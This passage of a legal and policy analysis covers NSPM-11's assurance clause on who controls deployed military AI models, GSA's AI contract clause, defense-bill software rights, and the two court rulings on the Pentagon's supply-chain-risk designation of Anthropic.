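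Each waiver must have a fixed length of no more than a year, and the agency must supervise the company more closely and take steps to reduce the risk. Within 30 days after the agency grants a waiver, its head must report it in writing to the president's assistants for national security and for science and technology, and cannot delegate the report.

The agency sends the White House this report after granting the waiver, so it does not need permission first. The memorandum also does not forbid a second waiver when the first one ends, so an agency could keep a disfavored supplier for years if it reported each waiver.

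Breaking Defense saw the waiver as a way for the NSA to go on using Claude Mythos, although the memorandum names neither the agency's contract nor the model. A waiver would excuse the NSA from ending the contract, but nothing in section 3(b) excuses it from the assurance clause, so it would still have to make sure that Anthropic could not disable a model NSA analysts depended on.

Agencies do not have to tell Congress or the public about waivers or terminations under section 3(b). A company could therefore be working under a waiver without its competitors knowing.

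### What agencies had to write by October

Trump set deadlines of 90 and 120 days for most of the documents that could turn the memorandum into practical rules.

| Document | Responsible officials | Due in 2026 | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Hegseth | September 3 | Not specified |
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | September 3 | Not specified |
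| Classified annex | Not specified | September 3 | Secret |
| Updated procurement processes | Hegseth, the Director of National Intelligence and heads of agencies with intelligence units | October 3 | Not specified |
| Strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Hegseth, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director | October 3 | After White House review |
| Standard testing methods | Hegseth, through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence | October 3 | After White House review, where appropriate |

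The deadlines have passed, but that does not show whether agencies met them. NSPM-11 does not require an announcement when a document is finished. The testing methods were due at the White House on October 3, and publication could come months later. The annex is secret by design, and an agency can change its procurement processes through internal instructions that outsiders do not see.

None of these assignments requires anyone to write a standard contract term for the assurance clause. The procurement review covers how to get new models quickly from several vendors. The governance policy comes closest, because it must follow section 2 and include requirements for implementation and reporting. Agencies must then update their own policies to match. The first update has no deadline, but agencies must review their policies every year after it. They could meet every deadline in the table without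 changing any contracts.

### GSA's clause for language models

GSA has produced much more detailed contract language, and its drafts are public. The clause, numbered GSAR 552.239-7001 in the agency's purchasing regulations, draws on earlier White House policies about buying AI. It does not implement NSPM-11, which Trump signed three months after GSA published the first draft. Still, the Pentagon can buy through GSA's contracts, and the negotiations over the clause show which terms AI companies will resist.

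The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), resembled what Hegseth had demanded from Anthropic. It gave the government an irrevocable license, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing work because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The vendor would not have had to retrain the model or change its weights, so a refusal learned in training could have stayed. But the vendor would probably have had to remove any filter that enforced its own usage policy. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, by the law firm Burr & Forman, discussed the draft alongside the Anthropic dispute, which had led to the ban on Claude days earlier.

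*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA removed both terms from its second draft on June 17. Trump had signed NSPM-11 twelve days earlier, so GSA was loosening its demands on vendors while the White House was telling national security agencies to tighten theirs.

After receiving more than 75 further comments, GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", a policy that departs from its regulations until the agency finishes a formal rule. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, had to use it from October 19, and may add it to existing contracts, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The clause covers purchases of language models, chatbots, AI agents and office software in which a language model is a material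 feature, if the model handles government data. It does not cover AI that a contractor uses only for its own internal work.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government may suspend use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Notice of weaker safeguards | Within seven days | Within seven days | Within seven days |
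| Vendor's liability for removing the system after a termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |
| Other companies covered | Anyone who provides, operates or licenses the AI | Companies with certain roles, such as developing the model | Subcontractors that handle government data |

The clause gives the government a right to suspend use of the model, similar to the off switch that NSPM-11 leaves with officials, but it does not remove the vendor's own off switch. It overrides a vendor's terms of service only where the two conflict, and a vendor's right to cut off a customer who hasn't paid does not obviously conflict with the government's right to stop using the model. To satisfy the assurance clause, an agency would have to add a term that removes the vendor's right.

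Even this limited override was a considerable change. For about a decade GSA had tried to match commercial software terms where the law allowed, according to JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*.

The rule on model changes requires only that vendors give notice. They have seven calendar days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the model's answers worse, so a buyer might use a model for a week before learning that a filter is gone. Because a stricter filter does not weaken safeguards, a vendor would have to report one that blocks official work only if it counted as making the model's answers worse.

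The earlier drafts also covered model replacement. GSA's March draft asked vendors to make reasonable efforts to let agencies try a major new version alongside the old one for 30 days, and a minor one for 15. The June draft required 30 days' notice of material changes such as a replacement, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Thirty days would be enough to run many tests, but it may not be enough for the Pentagon to approve a new model.

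### What the companies objected to

Many objections were about responsibility for other companies' models. A contractor that resells access to a model may know little about how the developer trained it and cannot stop the developer from changing it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that firms can answer only for what they control. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called it unworkable to pass the duties on to developers of open-weight models, who may not know that a contractor has downloaded their models. Nvidia wrote that obligations should "follow the data, not the model’s authorship".

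GSA largely accepted Nvidia's principle. The final clause defines a subcontractor as a company that handles government data in connection with the contract. That definition suits a clause about protecting data, but it would leave a gap in a clause about control. Anthropic delivers Claude Gov to partners and cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so it might not count as a subcontractor, even though it decides what goes into the model's next version. If the Pentagon copies GSA's structure for the assurance clause, it will need a definition that also covers companies that can disable or change the model.

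*Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), filed by a trade group, objected to the wording on material changes and asked GSA to replace an absolute rule with one based on risk. That would spare vendors from reporting harmless changes, but they would have to judge the risk themselves, often without knowing how an agency uses the model. The final clause still refers to a "material change that materially increases" certain problems. Much like "materially modify" in NSPM-11, that wording leaves open which changes count as material.

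Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the whole rule, but procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman said "Hallelujah" when GSA cut most of the references to "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, also welcomed the shorter text. But the clause still requires reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity, and Anex-Ries warned that an official could use this requirement to try to "force the hand of a vendor". The assurance clause does nothing to limit such government pressure to modify a model.

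### The Pentagon's October guidance

The Pentagon issued its own contract language on October 20, in the memo from its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia. The memo, as Harper reported, carries out Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI", not NSPM-11. Of its three templates, the first helps an office decide how much information it needs about a model, the second tells bidders what documents to submit, and the third provides language for the contract. Each part of the Pentagon must follow the White House's policy but can adapt the templates' wording.

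Harper's account of the templates covers truthfulness and neutrality, but not who can switch off or change a model. The templates could still matter under section 3(b). Section 2 of NSPM-11 forbids ideological bias in the AI that agencies use, so a vendor that repeatedly broke a truthfulness or neutrality term might show the kind of pattern that requires termination.

According to an attachment to the memo, the Pentagon will usually learn more from a source close to the model's developer than from a company further down the supply chain. Promises about control are also usually more reliable when they come from a source close to the developer. A reseller can promise that nobody will alter a model without approval, but it may be unable to keep that promise unless its own agreement with the developer includes the same commitment.

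These templates came 15 months after Trump's 2025 order, following guidance from the White House budget office. At that pace, the Pentagon would have standard language for the assurance clause around September 2027. It could move faster, since Hegseth allowed only 180 days for the "any lawful use" terms. Individual offices can also negotiate assurance terms without waiting for a template.

### Congress and rights to software

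Congress has approached the problem mainly through rights to data and software. Section 6602 of the previous year's defense bill directed the intelligence agencies to develop model contract terms that reduce their dependence on proprietary information and make it easier to connect systems from different vendors. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, the bill did not require agencies to use the terms, but stronger rights would make it easier to leave a vendor that performed badly.

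The defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027 could go further. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The Senate version has more than a dozen provisions on AI. Both versions would make "government purpose rights" the default for software the Pentagon buys. With these rights, the government can use and change software and share it with other contractors for government work, but cannot let them sell it commercially.

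The House would apply the default to all software and technical data under a contract, while the Senate would limit it to noncommercial products and services (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). An ordinary commercial model would therefore probably fall outside the Senate's version. It is less clear whether a model made specially for the government, such as Claude Gov, would too.

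If a developer delivered a model's weights and they counted as software, the House version could let the Pentagon hire another company to maintain or retrain the model after the developer left. Unlike the assurance clause, this would make agencies less dependent on the developer for corrections.

Industry opposes the default. A contractor that wanted to keep tighter control of its software would have to prove its case with "clear and convincing evidence", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Chamber argued that the Pentagon can already negotiate and pay for extra rights, and preferred another House proposal that would create a mediation body and an ombudsman for intellectual property disputes.

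The Chamber's objection is stronger for AI models than for most military software. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, and a developer that feared losing control of the weights could refuse to deliver them and sell only access to a model on its own servers. The Pentagon would then have broad rights to software it never received, and the vendor could still switch the model off.

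## Exclusion as a supply chain risk and the two court rulings

A supply chain risk designation is a stronger sanction than termination because it can also keep a company's products out of future Pentagon systems, even when they are built into another company's software. Congress granted the power to make these designations, and that power doesn't depend on NSPM-11. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3, 2026, three months before Trump signed the memorandum.

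Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. On August 27, Judge Lin in California set aside the designation under one statute. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the designation under the other, 2–1. The appeals court's ruling matters more to other developers because part of its reasoning concerns how Anthropic trains Claude, and every developer trains its models.

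### Two definitions of supply chain risk

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from the defense authorization act for fiscal 2011. Congress was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code reaching the military through the global technology industry. Section 3252 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding forces. In 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements."

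The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created a similar power, now at 41 U.S.C. § 4713. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the power applies across the federal procurement system. Congress passed the act around the same time it banned products from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei.

| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
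| Who can use it | The Pentagon | Agencies across the government |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Where a company can challenge the decision | A federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit |

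A company that openly insists on a contract term is hard to describe as an adversary subverting a system, but easier to describe as a person manipulating a product, because people can manipulate things openly and for good reasons.

Both statutes require a written finding that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The 2018 act also gives the company notice and a chance to respond before exclusion, except in urgent cases. The company then has 60 days from the notice of exclusion to petition the D.C. Circuit, according to Lawfare. Anthropic filed its petition on March 9 and sued in California the same day over the section 3252 designation and the announcements by Trump and Hegseth.

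A designation covers much less than Hegseth's February 27 post, which told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude under section 3252 for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The lawyers said contractors could also use it under a general license to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

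### The California ruling

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation together and found that all three were unlawful retaliation for speech. Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its public statements, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the statements were a substantial motive for the response.

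Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. In his memorandum, Michael complained that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and attributed the growing risk partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government replied that it would have judged Anthropic just as risky if the company had refused in private. Lin disagreed. The two restrictions had been in force for two years while the Pentagon vetted and praised the company, and no official had mentioned a supply chain risk until the press reported the dispute.

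Lin also pointed out that Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's public statement. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic also refused the contract term in that statement, and Hegseth had already set the deadline and threatened the designation. The timing would be the same if the officials cared only about the contract. Michael's written complaints about the press are much harder to explain by the contract alone.

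Courts apply a more lenient First Amendment test when the government reacts to speech as a customer than when it does so as a regulator. Lin held that the lenient test did not apply because Hegseth had tried to stop private companies from dealing with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military. She added that the government would lose under that test too. At the July hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

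Lin's second constitutional finding concerned due process, the rule that the government must generally warn people before it takes away something they have a right to. Lin held that Anthropic had a right to be considered for Pentagon contracts, though no company has a right to receive one, and that officials took that right away while publicly damaging the company's reputation. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. A warning might have changed the result, because the main risk in Michael's memorandum was that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, a misunderstanding the company "could have readily dispelled".

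Michael had argued that restrictive contract terms met the statutory definition in section 3252 because they gave Anthropic "an operational veto". Lin read the definition as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on a term.

She also found little evidence behind the decision:

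- **The risk assessment:** Pentagon rules require one from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.
- **Less intrusive measures:** Hegseth had to tell Congress which ones he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters that discussed none.
- **Timing:** Michael's memorandum was ready one business day after Hegseth announced the result.
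- **Later conduct:** On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Michael's email is the most damaging of these. If he believed Anthropic might sabotage a military operation, it is hard to see why he was still trying to sign a contract with it. The government's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, so the government can't easily argue that a contract would have removed the danger.

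Lin's ruling does not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude or stop agencies from lawfully ending their contracts with Anthropic. She called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" and reasoned that the designation was unnecessary because the Pentagon could remove Claude through its ordinary purchasing powers. The government objected that those powers would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. That concern is reasonable, since the Pentagon gets Claude through other companies, but Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum. Lin also noted that the ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with companies that the government has barred.

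Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and dismissed claims against agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. At the May 19 hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that unpredictable AI and a lack of trust in the vendor could justify the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

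Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September, and Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny quotes them as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a security risk. They began with the wording of the 2018 act, reasoning that "any person" includes Anthropic and that a company that designs a product not to do certain things can "manipulate" the design to "deny" some of its function.

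The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic's main technical defense was that it had no back door or kill switch and could not access a deployed model. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". To get a newer model, the Pentagon has to accept whatever refusals Anthropic has chosen to train into it.

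The majority was right that the Pentagon depends on Anthropic for improvements, but depending on a supplier's next product is different from being exposed to sabotage. If a new version refused too many requests, the Pentagon could reject it. That would leave it with an old model and a good reason to change vendors, but no operation would have failed. The majority's argument is stronger for changes too subtle for the tests to find, but the Pentagon offered the California court no evidence that Anthropic had made or planned such a change.

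The Pentagon's evidence of danger included the episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, and the software supplier was Palantir. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

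The judges were also more willing than Lin to accept that no measure milder than exclusion would work. They wrote that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining how each of the Pentagon's main contractors might use Claude. This reason is practical, but it would justify completely excluding almost any supplier whose product many contractors use.

On the question of notice, the majority held that the need to act quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear from Anthropic after excluding it. The Pentagon sent its supporting documents on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reverse his decision on June 3, two days before Trump signed NSPM-11. The judges reasoned that an earlier challenge would not have helped, because this one had failed. Lin had been less willing to assume this about an official who had already announced his decision publicly.

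The claim of urgency is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's wish to keep using Claude for up to six months, a contradiction Anthropic raised in March. The best answer is that stopping contractors from building Claude into new systems can be urgent even if removing it from old ones takes months.

On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy about AI safety, but found that this advocacy had not caused the exclusion. In the majority's view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department "deemed essential". In April, the judges had similarly called the refusal the "impetus" for the designation, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

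### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read "manipulate" more narrowly. In the 2018 act, the word comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Henderson inferred that Congress meant intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She concluded that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

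Courts often reason as she did, assuming that a general word after a list of specific ones means something of the same kind. If a law forbade people to "burn, smash or otherwise alter" a public statue, few would think it banned cleaning one. The majority's reading also makes the rest of the list nearly pointless, since anyone who sabotages a product has manipulated it.

A serious counterargument is that Congress had section 3252 as a model in 2018 and chose different words. It replaced "adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate", and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. If Congress had wanted to require a bad motive throughout, it could have copied the older definition.

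But the change to "any person" may have had a narrower purpose. A dishonest employee of a loyal American company can sabotage a product without being an adversary of the United States, and the new wording covers that employee. The wording identifies who can create a risk but does not settle which acts count. The change from "subvert" to "manipulate" is harder for Henderson to explain, although "manipulate" often implies deception in ordinary speech.

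Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and argued that Congress's own statements about the threats behind the law point to a different reading. Such statements help Henderson's case, but judges disagree about how much weight to give them when the text can support either reading.

### How both rulings can stand

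The two courts reviewed separate decisions under separate laws. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive authority to review exclusions under the 2018 act, so Lin could not rule on that designation. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252, but held that they did not control its case. Conduct that falls outside section 3252's definition can therefore still meet the one in the 2018 act.

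| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
| Does Anthropic meet the definition? | No | Yes |
| Was the action retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic need notice beforehand? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Both courts considered the same dispute and much of the same evidence, including Michael's memorandum, but disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Some of the difference arises because Lin also reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, which were broader and more angrily worded than a formal exclusion. But Lin found that the section 3252 designation was itself retaliatory, and Hegseth made it on the same day as the one the D.C. Circuit upheld.

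Neither court has to follow the other. Appeals from the California court go to the Ninth Circuit, which had paused the government's appeal of Lin's March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal her August ruling as well. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with her about retaliation, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take up the dispute.

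For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling bars the government from enforcing Hegseth's wider boycott or carrying out Trump's order against the company. A civilian agency head would have to make a separate finding to exclude Claude under the 2018 act.

### Which developers could avoid the definition?

If training a model to refuse some requests counts as manipulating it, the definition covers nearly every company that sells a model. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests and claims more ongoing control over its classified service than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. Google has agreed to adjust its filters on request but still decides how to train Gemini. Even a developer that publishes its weights decides what the next version will refuse, although an agency with enough expertise could retrain its own copy.

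A developer could therefore comply with NSPM-11's assurance clause and still meet the majority's definition of a supply chain risk. For example, it might give the Pentagon the model's weights, keep no remote access and need official approval for each update. It could not then disable or change the deployed model, but it would still train the next one.

A supplier can meet the definition of a supply chain risk without being excluded. Read literally, the definition covers every supplier, because it includes the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, and every supplier has employees who could. The other required findings limit exclusion, especially the finding that it is necessary for national security. Anthropic stood out because it had told the Pentagon that there were lawful uses it would not support. A developer that accepts "any lawful use" has agreed to support them all, and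 would break its contract if it trained a model to block one.

Thayer (2026) makes a similar distinction in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but sees danger when a vendor the military relies on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

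This reply shows why the Pentagon would not have to exclude every developer. But it also means the definition does almost nothing to distinguish one developer from another. The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is then that Anthropic refused a contract term, and the secretary decides which terms are essential. A future secretary could demand that a developer remove a safeguard against questions about biological weapons, and treat a refusal as evidence of risk. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face this kind of choice.

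The government warned that Anthropic could secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights." Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by signing. If signing does not reduce the risk, it is unclear why a developer that signed is safer than one that refused. The government can answer that a refusal is evidence of a company's intentions. But the majority said the definition does not depend on intentions, so this argument would have to rest on the secretary's judgment about whom to trust.

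### The request for rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, either before the same three judges or the full court. The company argues that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the court's decision conflicts with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit rulings.

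The argument about notice gained some support on August 18, when the D.C. Circuit held, in a case brought by the Chinese company Hesai, that the Pentagon should have let the company respond before labeling it a Chinese military company. Lin relied on that decision nine days later. The Pentagon can distinguish the Hesai case by pointing to the urgency the majority accepted in Anthropic's case, but a full court might examine the claim of urgency more closely.

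Other companies have an interest in the outcome. On the day of the ruling, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected in a statement titled *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians have since urged the full court to hear the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

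The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. That is a small sample, and appeals courts refuse most requests for a full-court rehearing.

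A majority of the court's active judges would have to vote for a full rehearing. That vote would normally cancel the panel's judgment but would not by itself lift the exclusion. The court would still have to suspend the designation, which it declined to do in April, or strike it down at the end of the case. If the judges refuse to rehear the case, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take it.

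## Who should have the final say over a deployed military model

The court rulings on Anthropic are about when the Pentagon may exclude a supplier, so they do not settle who should control a model the military already uses. Under the assurance clause, the government should have that control.

Few critics have defended letting a company hold the off switch. Anthropic denied having one, and Amodei wrote on February 26 that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The main disagreement is about how much influence a developer should keep without an off switch, and about who makes the executive branch obey the law.

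### The government's argument

The case for the clause has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Decisions about the use of force belong to officials who answer to voters.
2. A vendor that can disable or alter a military AI system has a veto over those decisions.
3. Therefore, no vendor should have that ability.

In NSPM-11, the White House attributes public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from elections down to the people who carry out a mission. Hegseth made the same point more bluntly on February 27, writing that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the destiny of the armed forces.

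The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) also argued from fairness. Thayer wrote that a company cannot expect the benefits of being embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O’Neill (2026), AFPI's chief legal affairs officer, warned against leaving operational control to "a private permission structure".

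AFPI filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. Retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Those briefs concerned the supply chain risk designation, so they are weak evidence of what their signers think of the assurance clause.

Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that elected leaders and their appointees should decide when to use force. It is less clear how well voters can hold them to account. Voters cannot judge a classified operation they never hear about, and people abroad, who may suffer most from a faulty model, have no vote. But giving the decision to a company would solve neither problem, because a chief executive does not answer to voters or to people abroad. Both problems are better arguments for giving Congress and the courts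 a stronger role.

The claim that a vendor's switch amounts to a veto is easier to dispute, because a veto blocks a particular decision. To block an operation, a vendor would need to know about it in advance, and Anthropic could not even see the Pentagon's prompts. Without that knowledge, a vendor could only threaten to shut off everything, and the threat would lose its force once the Pentagon had another supplier in place.

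Even so, a crude threat can influence military decisions. A commander who knew that a company could switch off a model at any time might avoid operations the company would dislike, even if the company never complained. AFPI argued in its brief that a vendor's ability to "withhold, alter, or condition access" to critical technology can create a risk without intent to sabotage. This is the best argument for a rule limiting what vendors are able to do, because it applies to well-meaning companies as much as to hostile ones.

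However, Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a "veto" because it refused a contract term, not because it could switch Claude off.

The government's argument therefore supports removing a vendor's technical control of a deployed model, but it does not show that a vendor must sell its model for every lawful use. That conclusion also requires the premise that a company that supplies the military at all must do so without conditions. O'Neill comes close to defending this premise, arguing that a company that sells into the defense system and markets itself as indispensable cannot "claim the right to decide" when the country may use its technology. But suppliers in most markets set conditions, and a customer who dislikes them can buy elsewhere.

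The conclusion also depends on whether the ban would drive developers away from government work. In *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), TechNet and three other trade associations warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk if an agency could turn a contract dispute into a security finding. The assurance clause is milder than a designation because a company can learn what it requires before signing. But a developer that must give up control of its most valuable product may make the same calculation. Horowitz asked how the United States would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

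The military could also lose access to a model in many ways the ban doesn't address. Iranian drone strikes earlier in 2026 knocked out power to Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. A military that wants its AI available in wartime needs spare capacity and a second supplier anyway, and once it has them, a single vendor's kill switch matters much less. NSPM-11 orders agencies to seek both, so the administration can fairly argue that the ban is one precaution among several.

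Breaking Defense quoted Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, as having "absolutely no question whatsoever" that the memorandum came from the Anthropic dispute. If so, the dispute is an odd basis for the clause, since Anthropic had no kill switch in the Pentagon's systems. Hosted services are a stronger basis because their vendors clearly have one.

### The argument for leaving developers some power

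The opposing argument has the same form:

1. Developers know best how their models fail.
2. Some faults appear only after the military has started using a model.
3. Therefore, taking away a developer's power to act removes a check on harm.

In a January 15 email to the Pentagon, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposed limits were based on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and did not second-guess the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. One of Anthropic's worries was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. For example, an analyst who asked about one suspect might also receive a file on the suspect's relatives. An order to obey the law would not reliably prevent this, because the analyst never asked for the extra file.

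At the D.C. Circuit's May hearing, Judge Katsas set aside the worry about a kill switch but said the Pentagon was still concerned that Claude was "unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Katsas treated this as a reason to distrust Claude, but it is at least as good a reason to keep a model's developer closely involved, since any company's model would be unpredictable.

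One reply to the claim that developers know best is that the military can find faults through its own tests. NSPM-11 calls for a test range for national security uses of AI, if Congress provides the money. Government testers can also try a model on real intelligence reports that the developer's staff may never see, and they know what harm a mistake would do. This weakens the claim because, although the developer knows more about the model, the agency knows more about the job the model does.

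Tests are less helpful against faults that appear later, when an enemy invents a new way to deceive the model or staff start using it for a job it wasn't tested for. Even if the agency saw the resulting errors first, the developer might understand them sooner.

A better reply is that the developer can advise the military without controlling the model. If it finds a fault, it can tell the Pentagon, and a commander can stop using the model. NSPM-11 partly provides for this by directing agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies. These may include sharing threat intelligence and joint red-team exercises, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. But the partnerships are for protecting models from theft and attack, and NSPM-11 does not oblige any official to act on a developer's warning.

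Whether advice is enough depends on whether it seems more likely that officials will ignore a good warning or that a company will shut down a model it should have left running. The public record contains no clear case of either in a military operation. Officials have a motive to discount warnings, since Hegseth told them in January that delay was riskier than imperfect alignment. Companies also have a motive to shut a model down too quickly, because doing so protects them from blame for what it does next.

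The government's other reply is that a developer's power over a military model is a security risk. Someone who breaks into the developer's systems, or a dishonest employee, may be able to use whatever power the developer has. Even remote access meant for repairs can be used to damage the model.

### A hidden fault during an operation

Suppose a naval task force uses a model to combine radar, radio and shipping reports into a single list of nearby vessels. Three days into an operation, the developer discovers that the model sometimes confuses two ships after their paths cross, so it can label a fishing boat as a missile boat. The developer has a fix ready, but the office that approves changes needs a week.

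With an off switch, the developer could remove the danger to the fishing boat within minutes. But it does not know whether the crews are using the same list to spot real attackers, in which case a shutdown could get sailors killed. It also does not know whether an officer confirms each ship's identity before anyone fires, in which case the fault is only a nuisance.

The commander knows both things but has not heard about the fault, so a quick warning would be better than a shutdown. The commander could keep the list running and order crews to use other means to check any ship whose path has crossed another's. The assurance clause allows this because it restricts only companies. Slow approval delays the fix but not the government's own decision to stop using the model or to double-check it.

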